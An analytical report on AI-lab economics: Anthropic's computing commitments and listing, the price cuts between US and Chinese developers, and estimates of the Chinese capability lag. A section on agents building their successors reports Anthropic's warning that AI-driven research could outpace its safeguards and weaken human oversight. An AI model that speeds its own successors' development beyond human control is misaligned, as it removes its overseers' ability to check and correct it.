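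Even this understates the bill for the next few years. If nearly $450 billion falls due between October 2026 and the end of 2030, the average is about $106 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual run rate in October. Tom's Hardware's estimate for the five largest deals is similar, at $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio with a bill of $106 billion, it would need about $220 billion of revenue a year, 2.7 times its October run rate. Reaching that would take less than nine months at 45% growth a quarter, but more than two and a half years at 10%.

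Fixed computing bills also make it more expensive to lose customers to a rival. A hypothetical company with $80 billion of sales, $60 billion of fixed computing costs, and other costs equal to a fifth of sales makes a profit of $4 billion. If a rival's better model takes a tenth of its sales, that profit becomes a loss of $2.4 billion. If the company could cut its computing in line with sales, it would still make $3.6 billion. Gaining a tenth more sales would raise its profit to $10.4 billion, provided it had the capacity to serve the new customers. Small changes in sales therefore cause large changes in profit, and releasing a stronger model is one of the few ways to gain sales quickly.

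Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Muppidi and Hirsch reported, and many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

One of Anthropic's financing deals penalises slow growth. Anthropic may pay up to $42 billion of its Broadcom leases with notes that Broadcom can convert into shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert them at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Anthropic would also have difficulty passing on equipment it didn't want. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA said that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease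 to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer companies use them.

Some of the commitments are more flexible than their size suggests. The largest recent addition is Anthropic's deal with Musk's company, now SpaceXAI. The deal grew from $84.5 billion in the September draft to as much as $120.5 billion. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). From 2027, Anthropic can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and would then owe a little over $9 billion for the notice period rather than the full amount.

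Fixed costs alone also push a company to sell more, which is different from training stronger models. Anthropic used less than a third of its computing in the first half of 2026 to serve customers. At least $5.9 billion, or about $1 billion a month, went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its supply, so if it stopped that work for a month, it could sell some of the capacity instead. But customers want the capacity for the models that run on it, and they would have less reason to pay once a rival's model was better.

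The contracts also depend on agents succeeding outside programming. Anthropic told investors that the work of the world's knowledge workers was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, and this is the market that could justify its spending. Cabot Wealth found the customer stories in the prospectus impressive for software, cybersecurity and life sciences but weak elsewhere. If Cabot Wealth is right, Anthropic needs models that do office work better, which gives it another reason to keep training.

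### Agents that help build their successors

Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to write code, run experiments, prepare training data, test models and check them for safety. The company describes this as a feedback loop in which each version helps build the next, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). thezvi reads "closing the loop" as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop.

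The fear of falling behind follows from how such a loop would work. Suppose company B follows the same path as company A, three months behind. At a constant speed of research, A's lead is worth three months of work. If agents make research twice as fast at both companies, B is still three months behind on the calendar, but A now does in three months what used to take six. In general, a lag of *L* months is worth

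*sL*

months of work at the old pace, where *s* is the speed-up. The lag itself could also change. The leader may earn more and buy more computing power, while the follower can copy published methods and learn from the leader's products.

So the size of the speed-up matters a great deal. If agents can take over a share *f* of research time and do that part *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

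*s* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

Anthropic's filing includes a figure that could serve as a generous estimate of *k*. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If coding takes 30% of research time, doing it 45 times faster makes the whole process only 1.4 times faster, and a three-month lead allows just over four months of work at the old pace. If agents could do 90% of the work at that speed, research would go 8.3 times faster and the same lead would allow about 25 months of work. The 30% and 90% shares are invented, and the volume of code is a poor measure of its usefulness. But the example shows why a large gain in coding can bring only a modest overall speed-up, since people still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and judge the results.

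Anthropic also values its own use of Claude at the prices that customers pay. In April 2026 this value exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, for the first time. Between January and September it rose more than 250-fold, equivalent to doubling every month. List prices are well above what the computing costs Anthropic, so the comparison with salaries exaggerates what it spends. But if Anthropic really is turning customers away for lack of capacity, it also gives up sales by using Claude internally. Its willingness to do so suggests that it takes the loop seriously. Neither the value of its internal use nor OpenAI's "High" risk rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in AI self-improvement measures how much AI speeds up research.

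Other evidence suggests the speed-up is real but limited. Anthropic said in an amended November filing that it had not found any current model to have crossed its threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch. Its research spending also rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Higher spending doesn't rule out a large speed-up, since a company with better tools might choose to spend more, but agents have not yet replaced the computing and staff that research needs.

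In the same filing, Anthropic warned that it may soon reach the threshold and that AI-driven research could outpace its ability to develop and test safeguards. It admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration right away. It doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering changes to its safety policy to preserve human control. Yet Anthropic also told investors that internal use of Claude is "further strengthening our leadership position", which would give it a reason to hurry despite these risks.

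OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to hurry whether or not the loop works. If each thinks the other might achieve it first, both will invest, and they have to order the computing power more than a year before they find out whether it works.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October. On 18 November it priced the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion, or about $1.1 trillion without shares promised to employees. The public sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to investors including Google, Microsoft and AMD raised another $26 billion (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, valuing the company at around $2 trillion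 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

The money gives Anthropic room to slow down. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion raised in its public sale, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, because the founders sold the remaining shares. It already had $146.6 billion at the end of September, including unused bank credit. With the private sale, the total is about $252 billion, or 56% of its computing bills due by the end of 2030.

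If Anthropic's sales never grew again, it would take in roughly $344 billion by the end of 2030, based on October's pace. Payments to partners and marketing take about 19 cents of each dollar, which leaves $279 billion. Together with the money it already has, Anthropic would have about $530 billion to pay nearly $450 billion of computing bills, along with salaries and everything else. It could probably get through four years without growth, but it would have little left for the other half of its commitments, which come after 2030. The weakest assumption here is that sales would stay flat without better models, because customers have moved quickly to newer ones.

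Anthropic was not short of cash before the listing either. At the end of June, it still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.4 billion more than it spent, after investment in equipment. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and when its valuation rose, accounting rules required it to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

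Money from the stock market also comes with fewer conditions than money from suppliers. Google and AMD tie part of their funding to Anthropic's leases or to the installation of their equipment. Anthropic says the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources. Suppliers still have a large stake in the company. Nvidia planned to buy $10 billion of the privately sold shares, and Broadcom and the chipmaker TSMC also took part. All three benefit when Anthropic orders more computing power.

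The pressure comes from investors' expectations. A listed company has to report its results every quarter and answer questions about them, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO* points out. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the price it had set, valuing the company at about 25 times its annual sales at October's pace. For that ratio to fall to 10 without a fall in the share price, sales would have to reach $200 billion a year. Even before the listing, estimates of Anthropic's value had dropped from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion in late October as growth slowed and AI shares slid. Dario Amodei seems aware of the problem. Days before the sale, he said the best advice he had received was never to let the company be worth more than "it's really worth".

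A fall in the share price also hurts the company's staff, because many of them own shares. Its bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi, so bad news could also make borrowing more expensive. If a safety pause delayed a model by a quarter, investors would now see the delay in a public report and compare the company's progress with what rivals had released in the meantime.

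### OpenAI and the companies with other income

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026). Sam Altman has since called going public this year "ill-advised", and the company doesn't plan to list before 2027. OpenAI wants to see how the market receives Anthropic first, Yeni Şafak reports. Private investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, less than the $965 billion that Anthropic reported before its first confidential filing in June.

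As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to publish quarterly reports, but it is still under pressure to show growth to private investors, who can now compare it with Anthropic's published sales and daily share price. OpenAI's accounts are still confidential, so outsiders can't run the same test of flat sales on it. Its main computing plan, the $500 billion Stargate project, is similar in size to Anthropic's September commitments, but OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX.

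Companies with another source of income probably feel less pressure to keep releasing stronger models. Anthropic told investors that "substantially all of our revenue" comes from AI, whereas Google and Meta can rely on advertising if a model disappoints. Alibaba and Tencent also have large businesses outside AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot are closer to Anthropic's position, although DeepSeek began with money from its founder's hedge fund.

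### Whether Anthropic's voting rules protect it

Outside shareholders can't take control of Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of shares. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters however many other shares exist. Holders of Class N shares, mostly business partners, generally have no vote.

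The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic created the trust to help balance profit against its public mission. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. If the directors delayed a model for safety reasons and the share price fell, they could cite this duty in their defence.

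These rules protect the founders' freedom to decide, so their effect depends on what the founders want. thezvi concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. He thinks the Trust looks more like a body meant to ensure good corporate governance than AI safety. He also notes that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down on its own. The founders are responsible for the plan to use Claude to build better versions of Claude, and the listing has made them much richer on paper.

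Voting rules cannot stop shareholders from selling. If their selling lowered the share price, Anthropic would find it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares, and Broadcom would receive more shares for its notes. DeepSeek's founder kept control when he took outside investment, and the company has still kept releasing new models, so a founder with full control can be as eager to release models quickly as any shareholder.

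## How do Chinese companies compete on price, and how have US companies answered?

Chinese developers charge far less than Anthropic and OpenAI do for their best models. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 on Anthropic's Fable 5, $15 on Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 87 cents on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to Gordon's *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026). The American companies then cut their prices several times, while some Chinese companies raised theirs. By December, the price gap was still wide between the strongest models but had nearly closed between the smallest.

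### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A company that publishes a model's weights limits what it can charge, because others can run the model and pay only for "GPUs and energy", as Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement firm Larridin told Gordon. DeepSeek earns nothing, for example, from a bar in Beijing's technology district that runs its V4 Flash model on two workstations. The bar offers customers free tokens, much as other bars offer free Wi-Fi, according to B360's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026), an AFP report. Anthropic's prices for Claude have to cover its research spending as well as the cost of running the model.

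Latecomers can accept such losses more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic already had many paying customers by the time Chinese models became competitive abroad, and free weights would have given those customers a reason to stop paying. A developer with few foreign customers loses less revenue by giving its weights away, and it gains programmers who build on its model. Gordon (2026) reports in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* that Chinese companies also accept thin profit margins in the hope of making their models a standard. Gordon also reports that Alibaba's Qwen has won developers from Southeast Asia to the Middle East, and that Meta used Qwen in training its own Muse Spark.

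Open weights also ease foreign distrust of Chinese models. An American company that runs a Chinese model on American machines doesn't have to send its data to China. When Congress began examining Airbnb's use of Chinese models, the company replied that it used only a few, all open and all through approved US-based providers. That arrangement addresses the worry about data, but not the worry that a model could contain hidden flaws. Zhipu makes a similar argument to foreign governments. It announced GLM-5.2 days after US officials had cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and it told customers that nobody should be able to withdraw advanced AI from them.

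The strongest American products are mostly unavailable in China. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, and *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) describes a video creator in Chengdu who reached it through a virtual private network and paid through an intermediary until Anthropic blocked his account again. Chinese developers therefore compete mainly with one another at home, which can be expensive. SiliconFlow, which hosts other companies' models, spent 24% more on marketing in 2025 than it earned in revenue, according to Open Forum's *Will Chinese models win the AI price war?*.

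Some Chinese companies don't publish their best models. ByteDance has kept most of its models closed. Its chatbot, Doubao, had 100 million daily users during the February holiday, so ByteDance has less need for outside developers to spread its technology. Alibaba and Zhipu released some models in early 2026 without publishing the weights, at least at first, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which went on sale per token in November, is also closed. Gordon links the change to pressure to earn money. Baidu did the opposite in November and published the weights of a new low-cost model.

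### Who can afford low prices

Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so they have to publish accounts. Gordon relays their 2025 results. Zhipu's revenue rose 132% to 724 million yuan ($105 million), and its research spending rose 45%. It lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million), or about 6.5 yuan per yuan of revenue. MiniMax's revenue rose 159% to $79 million, and 70% of it came from abroad. It reported an adjusted loss of $250 million, or about $3.20 per dollar of revenue.

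These two ratios are hard to compare because an adjusted loss leaves out items the company considers unrepresentative, while Zhipu's figure is its total loss and may include accounting charges like the one that inflated Anthropic's. But neither company could have paid for its models out of sales, so both depend on investors, whose opinions change quickly. At times before mid-July, Zhipu's market value was over $127 billion, around 1,200 times its 2025 revenue. Its shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

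Alibaba and Tencent, by contrast, can pay for models out of other businesses. In 2025, Alibaba spent 123 billion yuan on capital expenditure, about 26 times Zhipu's loss for the year, and Tencent spent 79 billion. Much of this went into equipment that also serves their other businesses, so these figures don't measure their spending on models. Low prices still hurt Alibaba, whose net income fell by 66%, partly because of this investment. But it can sell a model at a loss and earn some of the money back from cloud customers, which Zhipu and MiniMax can't do on the same scale.

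### Rising prices in China

Chinese companies were raising prices before US companies started cutting theirs. Zhipu raised its subscription price by 30% in February, saying it had to invest more in computing power to maintain its service. In March, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent raised cloud computing prices by around 30% within ten days, according to a state television report cited by Open Forum. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then raised their AI prices several times, and the price of one Tencent model, HY2.0 Instruct, rose as much as fourfold, The Wire China reported.

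Agents were a large part of the cause. China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, while chips were scarce. Most internet businesses can subsidise early users and spread fixed costs over more users later, but with agents, heavier use mostly adds to the cost. Fuli Luo, who leads Xiaomi's language-model team, publicly warned other developers against a race to the bottom on price.

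DeepSeek was the exception at first. In April it launched V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. It later cut its prices permanently by 75%, which explains the July price of 87 cents. In early August, however, it told programmers to expect a "significant increase" in prices.

### The price cuts of 2026

The American price cuts began after two Chinese releases. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 performed close to Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests, and its output price was less than a third of Fable 5's. Dario Amodei and other observers had expected a Chinese model this strong to take at least another six months. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in the sell-off that followed.

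On 24 July, Anthropic released Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic advertised it as half the price of Fable 5, but *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists the same price for its direct predecessor, Opus 4.8. Customers got a better model without a price cut.

Six days later, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model, by 80% and the mid-range Terra by 20%, but left the price of the stronger Sol unchanged, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that Luna had been on general sale for only three weeks. xAI and Meta were also selling cheap models by then, and Meta had not released the weights of its newest one. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) called Anthropic the clearest holdout at the start of August.

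Anthropic responded to the price competition on 10 August by making Sonnet 5's temporary launch price of $2 and $10 permanent instead of raising it. Google had meanwhile halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash within weeks of its launch, though only until the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. On 21 August, OpenAI discounted Sol for three months. The company described the cut as 20%, but *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists a fall in the output price from $30 to $20, which is a third.

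Anthropic and OpenAI then released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost 20% less than Opus 5 for fresh input and output tokens, and 60% less for cached input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna cost half as much as the versions they replaced. Woolf writes that GPT-6 Sol disappointed users, so OpenAI replaced it a week later with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the price of cached input.

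An agent's bill depends on all three prices. The table applies them to the 20-step programming run from the earlier example, which reads 67,000 fresh tokens and 703,000 cached tokens and writes 10,000. Most of the prices come from Woolf's list, and those for DeepSeek's newer model are off-peak rates.

| Model line | Earlier price (fresh / cached / output) | Later price | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
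| OpenAI Luna | GPT-5.6, June: $1 / $0.10 / $6 | GPT-6, September: $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 | 20 cents, then 1.9 cents |
| OpenAI Sol | GPT-5.6, June: $5 / $0.50 / $30 | GPT-6.1, September: $2 / $0.10 / $10 | 99 cents, then 30 cents |
| Anthropic Opus | Opus 5, July: $5 / $0.50 / $25 | Opus 5.5, September: $4 / $0.20 / $20 | 94 cents, then 61 cents |
| Anthropic Fable | Fable 5, June: $10 / $1 / $50 | Fable 5.2, November: $8 / $0.20 / $40 | $1.87, then $1.08 |
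| DeepSeek Flash | V4, April: $0.14 / $0.0028 / $0.28 | V4.1, September: $0.15 / $0.003 / $0.60 | 1.4 cents, then 1.8 cents |

OpenAI's Luna now costs about the same as DeepSeek's Flash for this run; in June it cost 14 times as much. OpenAI charges less for fresh input and output, but DeepSeek charges less for cached input, so DeepSeek is still cheaper on long runs.

The cached price matters more the longer an agent works. Woolf estimates that Anthropic's 75% cut to Fable's cached price in September lowered the cost of using the model by 70% to 75%. That estimate is too high for most jobs. The saving is 28% in the 20-step run and 63% in a 200-step run.

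Prices kept falling in November. Fable 5.2 cost a fifth less than Fable 5.1, and OpenAI matched its price with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Meta released Muse Ember, a model for repetitive agent work, at 10 cents per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Alibaba's best model, Qwen4-Max, costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and its output price is about a ninth of what Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra charge. But Google's launch price for Gemini 4 Carbon, $2 for input and $10 for output, was temporary and due to double after 30 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

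### What a finished task costs

Price lists leave out how many tokens a model needs and how often it fails. If a model charges *p* per token, uses *T* tokens per attempt and succeeds in a share *q* of its attempts, it needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so each finished task costs

*pT* / *q*.

A model with a lower token price costs more per finished task if its extra tokens and extra attempts outweigh the price difference. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Sonnet 5 costs $10. In an example that ignores input tokens and uses invented output token counts and success rates, Sonnet writes 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while GLM writes 180,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. An attempt costs $1.00 with Sonnet and 79 cents with GLM, but a finished task costs $1.25 with Sonnet and $1.32 with GLM. GLM uses 1.8 times as many tokens per attempt and needs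 1.33 times as many attempts, so it uses 2.4 times as many tokens per finished task, at a price only 2.27 times lower. If GLM succeeded 70% of the time, a finished task would cost $1.13, less than with Sonnet.

Extra tokens raise the cost of a task, and GLM-5.2 uses more of them on complex tasks than comparable Western models, according to an Economist report that Open Forum cites. Token use can also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same list price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

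Price differences can also be too large for token use or success rates to offset. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave leading models 657 office and administrative tasks. The whole set cost nearly $1,000 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, $270 with GLM-5.2 and $14 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. V4 Flash used a billion tokens, the most of any model, and finished fewer tasks correctly than its rivals. But it cost 2 cents per attempt, against about $1.50 for Opus, so Opus would have to succeed around 70 times as often to cost less per correctly finished task.

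The formula assumes that someone can recognise a failure for free. With a cost *h* for checking each attempt, a finished task costs

(*pT* + *h*) / *q*.

Suppose, again with invented rates, that Opus succeeds on 80% of the office tasks and V4 Flash on 50%. Opus becomes the cheaper model once each check costs more than about $2.50, or three minutes of work by someone paid $50 an hour. Cheap models therefore have an advantage in programming, where tests do much of the checking. In office work, companies may be willing to pay more for a reliable model.

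Retrying also helps only if the model can do the task at all, and Chinese models still sometimes fail on tasks that take several days, according to Open Forum. But Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got more tasks right than every rival in Artificial Analysis's test and cost about a third as much as Fable 5, Open Forum reports.

### Chinese models inside American products

American companies have adopted Chinese models mostly for the easier parts of their work. DoorDash uses Kimi for what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" in programming. Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models, according to its chief executive. Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service. A Chinese entrepreneur in Los Angeles told Liu that GLM-5.2, which he runs on his own server, matches Claude for around 70% of his daily work. Lindy, which sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic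 from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4. According to Tunguz, it reported saving millions of dollars and getting better results on many of its main uses.

Customers don't always know which model they are using. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi. Users worked this out, and a co-founder later admitted that the company should have said so from the start. Open weights make this possible by letting a company retrain a model and sell it under its own name.

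Most of these accounts come from executives who want to show that they control costs, and nobody has published an audit of the savings. The accounts also don't show that the companies have stopped paying American developers. But they make switching a more credible option when large customers negotiate with Anthropic or OpenAI, which can lower prices even if few customers switch.

### Did Chinese prices cause the American cuts?

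Chinese competition best explains why OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. The cut came two weeks after Kimi K3's release, but K3 was probably not the main threat, since Luna already cost less to run on agent tasks than K3 or GLM-5.2. DeepSeek was a bigger threat. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4-Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. OpenAI also made larger cuts to its smaller models, lowering Luna's price most, Terra's less and Sol's not at all, which fits this explanation because cheap Chinese models can replace smaller models more easily.

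OpenAI made a similar cut earlier. *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, undercut the output price of OpenAI's o1 by more than 90%, and that OpenAI cut the price of its flagship by 80% within about five months. The timing doesn't prove that R1 caused the cut, but OpenAI has now made two very large cuts after a much cheaper Chinese rival appeared.

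OpenAI attributed the cuts to efficiency. It said that Sol, working under human direction, had helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20% and raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Even if these gains are separate, together they would lower costs by only about 30%. That could cover Terra's 20% price cut but not Luna's 80% cut, unless OpenAI had been earning a very large margin on Luna or had made other gains that it didn't quantify. Efficiency is a more convincing explanation for Opus 5.5's lower prices. Anthropic says the model needs less computing than Opus 5 and costs 40% less to run on typical workloads. Lower prices alone cut the cost of the 20-step run by 35%, and Anthropic says the model also uses fewer tokens.

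Rivalry between the American companies explains the autumn price cuts better than Chinese competition does. In Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026), Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian says that OpenAI and Anthropic "are engaged in a price war". Their prices are now very similar. On 10 November, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both cost $2 and $10, according to the price lists in Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026). A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra matched the price of Fable 5.2, and Gemini 4 Carbon's planned December price is the same as that of Opus 5.5. Fable also stayed at $10 and $50 for almost four months after Kimi K3 came out, which is hard to explain if Chinese competition set the price of the strongest models. The September cuts also came after DeepSeek had announced that its prices would rise.

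Customers also pushed for lower bills. Business users complained that Fable 5 used so many tokens that it exhausted their budgets, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026), and Anthropic responded within weeks with a model at half the price. This pressure is partly linked to Chinese competition, since customers have more bargaining power when a cheap substitute exists. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes companies both restricting their use of AI and moving to Chinese models.

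Price cuts can also increase a company's revenue. Revenue stays about the same after a 40% cut if customers use 67% more tokens, and after an 80% cut if they use five times as many. Anthropic told investors that lower costs per task "drive greater usage", according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Cut Prices. Here's Why That's Good News* (2026). On Vercel's gateway, the average cost of a token fell to 43% of its April level while total spending rose, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Better models account for some of that growth, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have had good reason to cut some prices even without pressure from China.

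## How far behind are Chinese models, and what sets the gap?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones, and one forecast has the lag growing to nine months. The estimates differ because researchers test different skills and count the months differently. Export controls, Chinese companies' smaller staffs and their copying of American models all affect the gap, but their effects are hard to separate. The size of the gap matters because low prices would win Chinese companies few customers if their models were much less capable.

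### Turning scores into months

A lag in months is the time since the leader first reached the score that the follower has just achieved. If the follower reaches a score on date *D* and the leader first reached it on date *T*, the lag is

*D* − *T*.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to the Intelligence Index, a general score from Artificial Analysis. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60 by then, but its score doesn't enter the calculation.

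A lag worked out this way is only correct on release day, and then grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore measures the lag every day and takes the average. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen just short of that the previous August, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November, with 153.5. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its first day and more than six months behind by 28 May, when Epoch's analysis ended.

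The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of nearly every leading closed model since GPT-5. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. By this generous rule, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May. The average rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher. The average gap was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

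### Six lags for one model

Two government institutes run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Each model also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers a wider range, including programming, science and mathematics. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

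1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together, which puts all the models on one scale, and then looks for an older American model of similar ability.

Both institutes tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also quotes Zhipu's own claim about the model's programming ability.

| Who measured, and what | Closed models that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
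|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, programming | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

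Zhipu based its claim on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI also used PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, so GLM-5.2 was weaker on programming tasks that its developer could not have seen. AISI puts less weight on its network result than on its short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

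DeepSeek and the US government disagreed even more about DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were two months older, while CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. On CAISI's scale, the newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4-Pro, which means it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

### Why the estimates differ

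The gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the benchmark. V4-Pro scored 90% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5, and the two were within four points of each other on all three mathematics tests. On PortBench, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer that reports mostly science and mathematics tests will therefore show a small lag. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which limited its ability to pick tests that favored a particular conclusion. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so it is useful that AISI's cyber estimate agrees with CAISI's.

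Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch says its four-month estimate may be too low for the same reason. Private tests are biased the other way, because testers often protect their questions by running Chinese models through outside hosts, and a poor host can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

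In June, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was 9 points, with Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2 at 51. By late November it was 18 points, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap has probably grown, but Artificial Analysis had meanwhile added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, including one of how often a model makes things up, so nobody can tell from these figures by how much. Kimi K3 also fell from third place in July to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

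A lag of several months can look tiny on a benchmark like LiveBench, where strong models bunch together near the top. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* covers an October analysis of LiveBench scores by Bloomberg Intelligence. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. If the scores are percentages of tasks solved, DeepSeek's model failed 14% more tasks than Anthropic's (18.9% compared with 16.6%).

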